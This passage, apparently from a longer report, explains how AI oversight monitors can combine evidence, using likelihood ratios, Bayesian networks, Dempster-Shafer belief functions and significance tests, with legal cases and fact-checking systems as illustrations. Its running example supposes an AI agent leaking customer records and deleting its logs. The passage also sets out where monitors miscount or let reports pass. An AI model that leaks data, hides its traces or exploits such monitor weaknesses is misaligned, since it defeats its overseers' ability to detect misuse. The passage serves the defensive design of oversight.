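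Even the right joint ratio gives 83 per cent in both versions of the example, because both contain the same three signs. Comparing the uploaded file with the exported one adds a fourth piece of evidence. Suppose that, among sessions with all three signs, the two match in 95 per cent of misuse sessions and 0.5 per cent of ordinary ones, where the ownership record was out of date. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 190 and raises the chance of misuse to 99.9 per cent. A mismatch lowers it only to 20 per cent, because an agent that compressed the records before uploading them would also produce a mismatch.

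Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. A complete log that shows no upload has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, so it counts against misuse. If logs disappear equally often in both kinds of session, a lost log has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of misuse unchanged. But if an agent deletes its log in 5 per cent of misuse sessions, and logs disappear in only 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions, a lost log has a ratio of 50.

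### Multiplication in the Sally Clark case

A calculation of this kind went badly wrong in a British court. Sally Clark's two baby sons died in 1996 and 1998, and a jury convicted her of murdering them. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. Squaring this figure gave 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. An appeal court later overturned the conviction.

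*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which the statistician prepared for the appeal, explains that squaring is valid only if the risk to the second child stays at 1 in 8,543 after the first has died of SIDS. That is implausible, because brothers share genes and a home, and the first death makes it more likely that something in either predisposes them to SIDS. Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case* describes a calculation that uses 1 in 1,300 for the first death and 1 in 100 for the second, which gives 1 in 130,000 for both. This is about 560 times the chance presented to the jury, and most of the difference comes from the higher chance used for the second death.

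Dawid considered another error more important. The figure of 1 in 73 million concerned only one explanation, and two murders in one family are also extremely rare. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2 billion, so the reasoning used against Clark would also have ruled out murder. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) likewise said that the jury needed to compare the two explanations. It criticised press reports that treated 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

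Dawid showed the correct method using invented probabilities of 1 in 5 million for two SIDS deaths and 1 in 15 million for two murders. If these are the only possible explanations, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of SIDS. Suppose the medical findings would appear in 1 in 20 cases of murder and 1 in 100 cases of SIDS. Their likelihood ratio of 5 changes the odds to 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5 per cent.

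A monitor can invite the same mistake by reporting that only 1 in 10,000 ordinary sessions looks like the one under review. If misuse sessions look like that just as rarely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the finding doesn't change the odds of misuse.

### From scores to likelihood ratios

Most monitors return a score, not a likelihood ratio. A designer can convert scores into ratios by running the monitor on labelled cases, a process called calibration. Suppose the labelled set contains 200 misuse sessions and 20,000 ordinary ones, and 60 of the misuse sessions and 40 of the ordinary ones score between 0.6 and 0.7. A score in that range then has a likelihood ratio of 30 per cent to 0.2 per cent, or 150. If the prior odds of misuse are 1 to 1,000, a session with a score in that range has a 13 per cent chance of being misuse.

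Calibration can also turn scores into probabilities, but these are valid only where misuse is as common as it was in the test set. Suppose half the test sessions contain misuse, and so do 70 per cent of the sessions that score 0.7. Because the prior odds were even, that score has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. In real use, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the same score implies about a 0.2 per cent chance of misuse. Alarms raised on the assumption that the chance is 70 per cent would almost all be false.

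A designer can calibrate a joint score in the same way. If a monitor reads the export, the upload and the ownership record together and returns 0.70, the designer can use labelled cases to estimate the likelihood ratio for that score. This ratio already accounts for the dependence among the three, so it doesn't have to be estimated separately. But the ratio is an average over every kind of session that receives that score, and it may be wrong for a particular kind.

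All these estimates are hard to make when misuse is rare. If about 1 session in 1,000 involves misuse, finding 100 real cases means reviewing about 100,000 sessions. Planted cases take less work to collect but may not resemble what a misbehaving agent would do. The rate at which the signs coincide in ordinary sessions is also hard to measure when it is low. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary sessions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no coincidences, and the estimated likelihood ratio would then be infinite. Estimating the rate to within about 20 per cent takes about 250,000 ordinary sessions.

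Treating all unlabelled sessions as ordinary can greatly understate the likelihood ratio, even when misuse is rare. Suppose a million sessions contain about 1,000 cases of misuse, and 500 of those show all three signs, as do 100 of the ordinary sessions. Counting all 600 as ordinary would cut the ratio from 5,000 to 833 and the estimated chance of misuse from 83 to 45 per cent. It is better to review the 600, because the share that turns out to be misuse directly estimates the posterior probability, without requiring the prior odds.

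Choosing signs and measuring their predictive value on the same data causes a further error. The 1 in 8,543 figure came from a study that had picked the three most predictive risk factors in its own data. Dawid warned that factors chosen this way predict less well elsewhere, often much less well. A designer who searches all 1,023 possible groups formed from ten signs for the most predictive group should therefore re-estimate that group's likelihood ratio on new sessions.

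### Costs and the threshold for acting

A probability doesn't determine what to do without the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose a leak that the system fails to stop costs $100,000, and shutting down an innocent agent costs $20,000. If p is the chance of misuse, a shutdown is worthwhile when

p × $100,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000,

which means odds above 1 to 5, or a probability above 17 per cent. An inspection that costs $500 whatever it finds is worthwhile at a much lower probability, 500/100,000 or 0.5 per cent.

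With these costs, the three dependence patterns lead to different actions. If the signs share one cause, the chance of 0.8 per cent justifies an inspection but not a shutdown. The other two patterns give chances of 34 and 83 per cent, which justify a shutdown if there is no time to compare the files first. The usual threshold of 50 per cent would be right only if the two errors cost the same.

The prior odds are often the least certain number, but a decision may not require an exact value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a paternity case in which only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would match the child genetically. The chance that the matching man is the father exceeds 90 per cent if the prior probability is above about 0.8 per cent, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree on the result. In the records example, a ratio of 5,000 justifies a shutdown if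 the prior odds are above 1 to 25,000, while a ratio of 8 requires prior odds above 1 to 40.

### How a Bayesian network represents joint support

A Bayesian network keeps track of many such dependencies. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether the agent uploaded a file, and arrows show which nodes depend directly on which. Each node also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Once somebody enters what the logs show, software updates the probabilities of all the other nodes.

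The simplest network for the records example has an arrow from "misuse" to each of the three signs. It has no arrows between the signs, so it treats them as independent within each kind of session and returns 34 per cent. Adding an arrow from the export to the upload, and from both to the server contact, lets the tables represent joint support.

| Sign | Chance in ordinary sessions | Chance in misuse sessions | Likelihood ratio |
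|---|---|---|---|
| Export | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Upload, given the export | 0.02 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Server contact, given both | 0.05 | 0.78 | 15.6 |

The three ratios multiply to about 5,000, as in the last row of the earlier table. The upload's ratio is still 8 by itself, but it rises to 40 after an export because ordinary sessions rarely contain both.

An extra node can represent a shared source of error. For example, a node for whether the log is genuine can have arrows to the export entry and the upload entry. If somebody finds signs of tampering, both entries become doubtful.

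Tables can also define how premises combine. The encryption rule needs four rows, with breach probabilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The Choquet integral couldn't produce this pattern. For the leak, the table can give this route a probability of 1 only when A, B, C and the linking relation are all true. If nobody has compared the files, the network weights the cases where the relation is true and where it is false by their probabilities, rather than treating it as false.

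This flexibility requires many numbers. With ten signs and every possible arrow, the tables need 1,023 probabilities for ordinary sessions and another 1,023 for misuse sessions. Leaving out an arrow reduces the total but assumes an independence that somebody should be able to defend.

### Redundancy and synergy in a murder trial

Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes charts that the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore introduced in 1913, long before computers could calculate with networks of evidence. Wigmore listed every proposition in a case and drew lines from the items of evidence, through intermediate conclusions, to the points the prosecution had to prove. He described the strength of each link in words and had no rule for combining those strengths.

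Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane used such charts, with probabilities added, to analyse the trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, whom a Massachusetts jury convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. Schum and Kadane charted 395 items of evidence. Of these, 164 bore directly on the charges, and the other 231 were ancillary, meaning they affected the strength of other evidence.

Two prosecution witnesses illustrate redundancy. Pelser testified to seeing Sacco at the scene, while Wade would only say that a man there looked like Sacco. If Pelser was certainly right, Wade added nothing, because a man who looked like Sacco was then bound to be there. Since Sacco must have been at the scene if guilty, Schum's formula for Pelser's testimony simplifies to

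ratio = h/(q × (h − f) + f),

where h is the chance that Pelser would report seeing Sacco if Sacco was there, f is the chance of the same report if Sacco was not, and q is the chance that Sacco was there though innocent. Suppose h is 0.8 and f and q are both 0.1. The ratio is then 4.7. If Wade was equally reliable, and there was a 20 per cent chance that somebody else at the scene looked like Sacco, Wade's testimony has a ratio of 2.7 alone but only 1.6 after Pelser's. The correct joint ratio is about 7.5, while multiplying the separate ratios gives 12.7.

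Ancillary evidence can change this calculation. A colleague testified that Pelser dived under a workbench when the shooting began. If he did, his account was equally probable whether or not Sacco was outside, so its likelihood ratio drops to 1 and Wade's returns to 2.7. Likewise, an oversight system that discounts a second alert because it repeats the first should restore the second alert's weight if the first proves unreliable.

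The firearms evidence is an example of synergy, Schum's term for joint support. The prosecution argued that the fatal bullet came from a pistol found on Sacco at his arrest, and that Sacco had fired that pistol during the crime. The first point is weak alone because someone else might have fired the pistol, but the two points together are much stronger than either one. The pistol connects the two points much as the file connects the export and the upload.

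No statistics existed for most of these events, so Schum and Kadane based their probabilities on judgments about the ancillary evidence and tried several sets of values. Schum found that large changes to some inputs hardly affected the result, while tiny changes to others affected it drastically. Oversight systems have better data on routine activity, but they too depend on judgment for new kinds of misuse.

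### When a second argument adds little or does harm

Engineers face the same problem when they support a safety claim with two separate arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a Bayesian network to study the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The first argument is that the system passed thousands of tests without a failure. This argument depends on the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. The second argument is a proof that the software meets its specification, but the proof gives little support if the specification is wrong.

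In one example, each of two arguments alone leaves a 12 per cent chance that the claim is false. Combining them reduces that chance to 4.5 per cent, whereas multiplying the two probabilities would give 1.4 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whether the two arguments are likely to go wrong together. In another example, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022 per cent if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8 per cent, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong then too. An AI monitor and the tests used to check it could share an error if their designers worked from the same mistaken list of forbidden actions.

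A second favourable argument can even reduce confidence. In one case that Littlewood and Wright constructed, confidence in the claim starts at 80 per cent. A successful proof alone raises it to 96.6 per cent and successful tests alone raise it to 99.96 per cent, but both together raise it to only 96.7 per cent. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, while a flawed system will almost never pass a check against a correct one. A successful proof therefore makes a wrong specification more likely. If the tests have already succeeded, adding the proof raises that probability from 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. A wrong specification usually goes with a wrong oracle, so the proof also makes the tests less convincing.

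Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the values in this example may be unrealistic and that the assumption about wrong specifications is deliberately pessimistic. The example still shows that favorable evidence should not automatically raise a score. They also found no general way to build the combined model from the two single-argument models, because neither includes how the arguments depend on each other.

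Researchers have begun to apply similar reasoning to advanced AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that a model won't enable cyber misuse, in which several independent claims must all hold. It concludes that reaching high confidence this way would be very hard and suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might work better. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose different calculations depending on how independent and diverse the subclaims are. Littlewood and Wright's evidence supports examining that independence and diversity first.

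### FactReasoner

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, apply a probabilistic network to the text that language models write. Most automatic fact-checkers ask a model whether the evidence supports each statement. FactReasoner uses a model only to judge how pairs of texts are related, and calculates the rest:

1. A language model splits an answer into statements that make sense alone, and a search retrieves passages relevant to each.
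2. The model judges whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, and how probable that relation is. In the fullest version, it also compares the passages with one another.
3. The system builds a network from these relations and calculates the probability that each statement is true. Statements above 0.5 count as supported.

Each statement starts with a probability of 0.5, and each passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. In the paper's example, one passage supports a statement with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. By the system's tables, the first passage multiplies the statement's odds by 3.9 and the second by 0.12. The statement's probability ends at 0.32, so it is probably false. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59. A majority vote would have tied on the first two passages and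 could not have used the third, which doesn't bear directly on the statement.

Marinescu and colleagues tested the system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each statement. All methods in this table used the same Llama model and the same retrieved passages.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.73 |
| FactReasoner, each statement with its own passages | 0.71 |
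| FactReasoner, each statement with all passages | 0.83 |
| FactReasoner, also comparing passages with one another | 0.83 |

The network outperformed FActScore only when it had the wider evidence. When each statement had only its own passages, the network did slightly worse, and comparing the passages added nothing because most of the relations found were simple agreement. Marinescu and colleagues did not give FActScore all the passages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain required a network. The statements in four other datasets were unlabelled, so those results can't show which method was more accurate.

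The quality of the pairwise judgments mattered more than the design of the network. In the version that compares each statement with all passages, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when a smaller, older model judged the relations. The system can also need far more judgments than FActScore. For a biography with 31 statements and three passages for each, it could need almost 2,900 comparisons, or about 11,500 if it also compares the passages with each other, while FActScore needs only 31 judgments.

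One of the network's two weaknesses in combining evidence is that it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two passages repeat one source in different words, and each supports a statement at 0.8. One passage alone raises the statement's probability to 0.80, and both together raise it to 0.94, even if the system recognises them as equivalent. The link between the passages makes their truth depend on each other, but each still multiplies the statement's odds separately.

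The other weakness is that the network can't represent joint support, because every relation connects only two texts. Marinescu and colleagues define a statement as supported if at least one passage supports it beyond dispute. In the records example, the export, the upload and the ownership record would each count as neutral towards the claim of a leak, so the claim would stay at 0.5 in both versions. A table connecting the claim to all three records and the linking relation would solve this, but a model would first have to detect that they belong together.

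A successor, *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), uses the same network to correct answers. Statements with a probability below 0.5 count as false, and those at exactly 0.5 count as unverified. A language model receives both kinds, along with the passages connected to the false ones, and rewrites the answer. The cycle repeats until enough statements are supported or a rewrite doesn't improve the answer. In one example, the share of supported statements rose from 42 to 93 per cent.

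Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that their correction method achieved higher factual precision than its rivals, but they measured precision with FactReasoner, the same system that guided the corrections. An answer could therefore score higher by matching FactReasoner's mistakes, and human labels would be a stronger test. The "unverified" label is also ambiguous, because a statement stays at 0.5 if the search finds nothing relevant and returns to 0.5 if one passage supports it exactly as strongly as another contradicts it.

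## Belief functions: keeping ignorance apart from doubt

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, separates missing evidence from evenly balanced evidence by giving each claim two numbers. One measures how far the evidence establishes the claim, and the other measures how far the evidence leaves the claim possible. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Clermont's idea that a juror can leave some belief uncommitted comes from this theory.

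### Mass, belief and plausibility

Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, gives the example of a friend, Betty, who reports that a tree limb fell on his car. He thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Betty is reliable. If she is, a limb fell, but if she isn't, he has learned nothing, because an unreliable witness can still be right. Her report therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of zero that none did, with the remaining 0.1 uncommitted.

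An analyst lists the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true, and divides a total mass of 1 among sets of answers. The mass on a set is the chance that the evidence shows that the true answer is in that set and nothing more specific. Belief in a claim is the total mass of the sets in which every answer makes the claim true. Plausibility is the total mass of the sets in which at least one answer makes it true, or equivalently, 1 minus the belief in the claim's denial. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance.

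| Evidence about the leak | Mass on "leak" | Mass on "no leak" | Uncommitted mass | Belief in a leak | Plausibility of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upload log is lost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong evidence on both sides, evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fairly reliable log clears the agent | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary neural classifiers can't represent the first row. As *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) points out, their scores have to add up to 1 across the possible answers even if the network has no evidence for any of them.

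### Dempster's rule

Suppose a network capture supports the leak claim with a mass of 0.6, and an unconnected employee's report supports it with a mass of 0.5. The claim is established unless both sources are unreliable, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The combined belief is therefore 0.8, or in general

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The same reasoning can also support a conclusion that no single piece of evidence supports. *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) describes a murder with three suspects: Peter, John and Mary. A witness who was sober with probability 0.8 reports seeing a man, which puts a mass of 0.8 on "Peter or John". A blond hair at the scene puts a mass of 0.6 on "John or Mary", the two blond suspects. Neither piece of evidence alone gives any belief that John in particular did it. But both are reliable with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and in that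 case only John fits, so belief in his guilt rises from 0 to 0.48.

Dempster's rule applies this reasoning to any two mass functions, m₁ and m₂. It multiplies the mass of every set B in one by the mass of every set C in the other, and gives the product to the answers that B and C share:

m(A) = 1/(1 − κ) × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summed over all B and C whose shared answers are exactly A.

If B and C share no answers, the two sources contradict each other. The rule discards those products, whose total is the conflict κ, and scales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose Betty says that a limb fell and Sally, who is equally reliable, says that none did. They can't both be reliable, so the rule discards 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This leaves 0.09 for each woman being the only reliable one and 0.01 for neither being reliable. After scaling, each account has a belief of 9/19, or about 0.47, and about 0.05 is uncommitted.

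### Giving mass to the link

When the only possible answers are "leak" and "no leak", combining the records in the example gives little or no support for a leak. If the export, the upload and the ownership of server S each leave all their mass uncommitted, combining them leaves belief in the leak at 0 and plausibility at 1 in both versions of the example. Using the support scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 as masses on "leak" raises the belief only to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.13.

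The analyst needs a longer list of answers, each stating whether A, B, C, the linking relation L and the leak claim are true. There are 32 combinations. The evidence for the export puts a mass of 0.9 on the set of 16 combinations in which A is true, and the evidence for B and C works the same way. A rule then states that if A, B, C and L are all true, the agent leaked the records. This follows from the meaning of the claim, so the rule gets a mass of 1.

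Without evidence about L, belief in the leak is still 0. If matching hashes put a mass of 0.98 on L, belief rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.64. A chain of steps would give the same product, but here the remaining 0.36 is uncommitted and doesn't count as evidence of innocence.

In version 2, the hashes differ, which puts a mass of 0.98 on "not L". Belief in the leak is 0, but its plausibility is still 1, because the agent could have sent customer records by another route. If a search of the agent's traffic puts a mass of 0.9 on "there was no other route", the plausibility falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.12. The method thus distinguishes an unproved accusation from one that the evidence has largely ruled out.

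Shafer used a similar rule to work out which part of his house was older. One piece of evidence gave 0.8 support to the idea that a partition had once been an outside wall. Another gave 0.98 support to the idea that the partition stood on the concrete floor of one section. Neither showed by itself which section came first. But Shafer had ruled out both being true if the oak-floored section was older, so together they gave 0.78 support to the concrete-floored section being older. Three more pieces of evidence raised this to 0.98. A Bayesian analysis of the same evidence also gave 0.98.

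### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that discarding contradictions can lead to an absurd result. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives the same patient 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) goes through the arithmetic. The doctors' diagnoses match only on the tumour, and multiplying its two probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Every other pair of diagnoses is contradictory, so the conflict is 0.9999. Discarding this conflict means dividing 0.0001 by what remains, 1 − 0.9999, which gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

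The combined belief in the tumour would still be 1 if each doctor had given it one chance in a million. The same could happen with two monitors, if one assigned 99 per cent to an upload being a back-up and the other assigned 99 per cent to its being a price list. If each assigned the remaining 1 per cent to a leak, Dempster's rule would give the leak a belief of 1.

Bayes' rule can have the same problem. When all the mass is on single answers, Dempster's rule multiplies the two figures for each answer and rescales the results. Bayes' rule does the same with likelihoods if the answers start out equally probable. The problem comes from the zeros, because an answer that one doctor gives no chance is ruled out whatever anyone else finds. The first doctor does this to concussion and the second to meningitis.

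### Replies to the counterexample

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the result to using Dempster's rule where its assumption of fully reliable experts doesn't hold. Discounting corrects for this by multiplying each of a source's masses by 1 − α, where α is the chance that the source is unreliable, and leaving α uncommitted. Discounting each doctor by even 1 per cent reduces the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.015.

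Other replies change the rule. Philippe Smets's version, described in *Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024), skips the rescaling and reports the conflict as a separate number. Ronald Yager's rule turns the conflict into uncommitted mass. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that at least one of two contradictory sources is right, so "meningitis" and "concussion" become "meningitis or concussion". The PCR5 rule, which *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* favours, divides each contradictory product between the two answers in proportion to their masses.

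| Rule | Belief in a tumour | Belief in "meningitis or concussion" | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 0 | None |
| Dempster, after a 1% discount | 0.015 | 0.980 | 0.005 uncommitted |
| Smets | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 reported as conflict |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 uncommitted |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0198 on the other two pairs |
| PCR5 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | None |

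*Zadeh Example*, a worked example for the R package dst, reaches the same figures as Dubois and Prade while keeping Dempster's rule. It follows R. Haenni's 2005 argument that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the problem. Each doctor considers only two diseases, and the new model requires only that the patient has a disease one of the doctors diagnosed. *DSmT*, a paper by critics of the rule, objects that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original.

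The critics also reject discounting as a general remedy. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that nobody can tell beforehand when the rule will fail, and that discounting a source after seeing an absurd result is an ad hoc repair. That objection is fair if a designer adjusts α until the answer looks right, but the designer can avoid it by measuring each monitor's reliability on planted cases before combining any verdicts. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights sources by their past performance in similar situations. In tests on 16 datasets, removing these weights lowered AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by 5 per cent.

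Cuzzolin reports that the choice of rule is still disputed because the right choice depends on how reliable and independent the sources are, which analysts seldom know. For oversight, reporting the conflict matters more than finding the perfect rule. When two monitors disagree almost completely, a reviewer has good reason to open the files, but a merged score from Dempster's rule or PCR5 doesn't show the disagreement.

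### Errors with a common cause

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds allow the combined belief from the network capture and the employee's report to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, not just 0.8.

Shafer's remedy is to include the common cause as a separate question. Suppose Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar, but both might have heard a dog. If each is otherwise 90 per cent reliable, combining their reports directly gives a belief of 0.99. If the evidence that no dog was there has a mass of 0.7, the belief falls to 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.69. For premises A and B, the question is whether the log is genuine. A Bayesian network would include the same question, and both methods require somebody to think of the common cause first.

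### Uses with language models

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) lists recent uses of the theory with language models, including resolving conflicts between retrieved documents and combining the verdicts of several model judges. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system that uses the theory to decide what to ask a client with a legal or medical problem. The system builds a network of relevant factors from reference documents. A language model then assigns masses to single answers, to pairs or, if a passage is vague, to the whole set of answers. Yager's rule combines these masses, so contradictions increase ignorance. The system first asks questions that should reduce ignorance, then questions that should settle conflicts between specific answers.

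The researchers tested the system on 211 legal and 1,273 medical exam questions, with a language model playing the client. They compared it with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that plans questions through prompts, and with a version of InfoGatherer that used ordinary probabilities. The table shows how often each found the right answer.

| Method | Legal, GPT-5-nano | Legal, Qwen3 32B | Medical, GPT-5-nano | Medical, Qwen3 32B |
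|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 32.8% | 60.8% | 63.8% | 59.5% |
| InfoGatherer with probabilities | 61.3% | 57.9% | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| InfoGatherer with belief functions | 66.5% | 64.3% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Belief functions scored 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points higher than probabilities, with slightly shorter dialogues. The advantage is consistent but modest, and the 5.2-point gain on the legal test with GPT-5-nano is only 11 questions. The probability version also treated all outcomes as equally likely whenever it couldn't extract a figure, so a more careful probabilistic model might have done better. On the medical questions, the choice of documents mattered more than the choice between belief functions and probabilities. Replacing the textbook passages with text written by the model raised the success rate with GPT-5-nano from 69.3 to 74.6 per cent.

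InfoGatherer decides when to stop by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members, and it answers once one member's total reaches 0.85. For a yes-or-no claim, this conversion turns complete ignorance back into 0.5. An oversight system that uses it should therefore record the uncommitted mass before converting.

In *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared Dempster's rule with two other ways of combining answers. They asked a model whether an abstract supported a claim, such as that human activity causes climate change, then reworded and negated the question and asked again. Across four sets of 60 abstracts, GPT-4 was right 56.3 per cent of the time with a single conventional question. Combining its answers raised this to 67.7 per cent with Dempster's rule, 66.9 with weights based on the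 answers' consistency, and 63.8 with weighted proportions. With the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-2, Dempster's rule was not the best of the three. Asking several times clearly helped, but the choice of rule made little difference.

The way they applied the rule may have hurt its performance. Answers from one model about one abstract are not independent, and the calculation treats "neutral" as uncommitted mass, although an abstract's lack of a position is itself a finding. Suppose the reworded and negated questions each produce 60 per cent neutral and 40 per cent supporting answers. Without discounting, Dempster's rule gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64 for support and 0.36 for neutral.

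Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, rejects the full theory for checking reports by AI agents that investigate computer failures. The outputs of different tools within one investigation are not independent, and modelling their dependence would take too much computation. GSAR instead sorts a report's statements into four groups: grounded in evidence (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), meaning a valid alternative perspective. Each statement has a weight that depends on its type of evidence, so a direct tool result can count for more than an inference. With W for the total weight of a group, the score is

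S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρW(X) + W(K)),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for contradictions. A report passes at 0.80 or above. Between 0.65 and 0.80 the system rewrites the summary, and below 0.65 it revises the investigation.

In tests on FEVER with several models as judges, setting ρ to 0 raised the average score by 0.058. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, counting complementary statements as ungrounded cut the number of acceptable outputs from 100 to 18 out of 200. The formula determines the direction of both effects, so the results measure their size, not whether the scores are accurate.

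The formula doesn't handle the records example well. Suppose a report states A, B, C and L, each with a weight of 1. If nobody has compared the files, L is ungrounded and the score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the hashes differ, L is contradicted, and with ρ at 0.5 the score rises to 3/3.5 = 0.86. The report then passes because there is evidence against its decisive statement. Since ρ can't exceed 1, a contradiction never lowers the score more than a lack of evidence does. Kamelhar's reason for avoiding Dempster's rule is sound, but the replacement loses joint support and ranks a statement with no evidence below one that the evidence contradicts.

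### Testing confidence calculations

Engineers have long tried to calculate how much confidence an argument for a system's safety deserves. Some of the proposed techniques use Bayesian networks and others use Dempster-Shafer theory (Rushby, 2017). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques, by Rushby's count. They found that proponents usually offered one example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They also showed that the techniques could give implausible results, and they knew of little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice.

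Bloomfield and Rushby's method relies on elementary probability, and they show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect it. This rules out some known faults, but it isn't the kind of test that Graydon and Holloway found missing. For AI oversight, planted cases could provide such a test.

### Where the masses come from

A set of 32 combinations has more than four billion possible groups of answers, and each could have its own mass. In practice, a source that makes one simple statement needs only one number. The records example needs five masses, one each for A, B, C and L, and one for the rule that connects them to the claim.

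Masses are hard to measure because a mass is the chance that a source is reliable, not the chance that it is right. Suppose a monitor answers yes-or-no questions, and is always right when it is reliable and guesses at random when it is not. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it is reliable only 80 per cent of the time, because it guesses correctly in half of the other 20 per cent. A designer who sets the mass to 0.9 instead of 0.8 overstates the evidence.

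Belief in a claim also isn't the probability that the claim is true. The network capture and the employee's report gave a belief of 0.8 in a leak, without any assumption about how common leaks are. If leaks occur in 1 session in 1,000, the analyst can add this as a third source, with a mass of 0.001 on "leak" and 0.999 on "no leak". Dempster's rule then gives

0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2) = 0.005.

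The belief falls to half a per cent, and the gap between belief and plausibility disappears because the base rate leaves no mass uncommitted. This figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that unreliable sources would have reported a leak whether or not there was one, and most unreliable employees don't report leaks every day. Likelihood ratios measured on past cases account for how rare false reports are, so they are the better choice where such cases exist. Belief functions are more useful for a new kind of misuse, for which nobody has a base rate and the system needs to show how much is unknown.

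## Significance tests for "any", "all" and "at least some number"

A designer has no past cases of a new kind of misuse but usually has thousands of ordinary sessions, and significance tests require only those. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if an assumption, called the null hypothesis, is true. A small p-value is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

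A designer can turn a monitor's score into a p-value by comparing it with scores from ordinary sessions. If s of n ordinary sessions score at least as high as the session under review, the p-value is (s + 1)/(n + 1). With 79 out of 999, it is 0.08. A system that raises an alarm at 0.05 or below raises false alarms in at most about 5 per cent of ordinary sessions, but if misuse is rare, most of its alarms can still be false.

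Suppose three independent monitors check an agent's file access, network traffic and use of passwords, and their p-values are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.10. None is below 0.05. Their combined significance depends on which hypothesis the designer wants to test.

### Is anything wrong anywhere?

The statistician Ronald Fisher's method tests the hypothesis that all three parts of the session are ordinary. It multiplies the p-values, which gives q = 0.08 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.00048. This product is not itself a p-value, because multiplying several numbers below 1 gives a small result even in ordinary sessions. Fisher showed that −2 ln q follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test. For three tests, this leads to

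p = q × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln q.

Here L is 7.64, so p = 0.00048 × (1 + 7.64 + 29.20) = 0.018.

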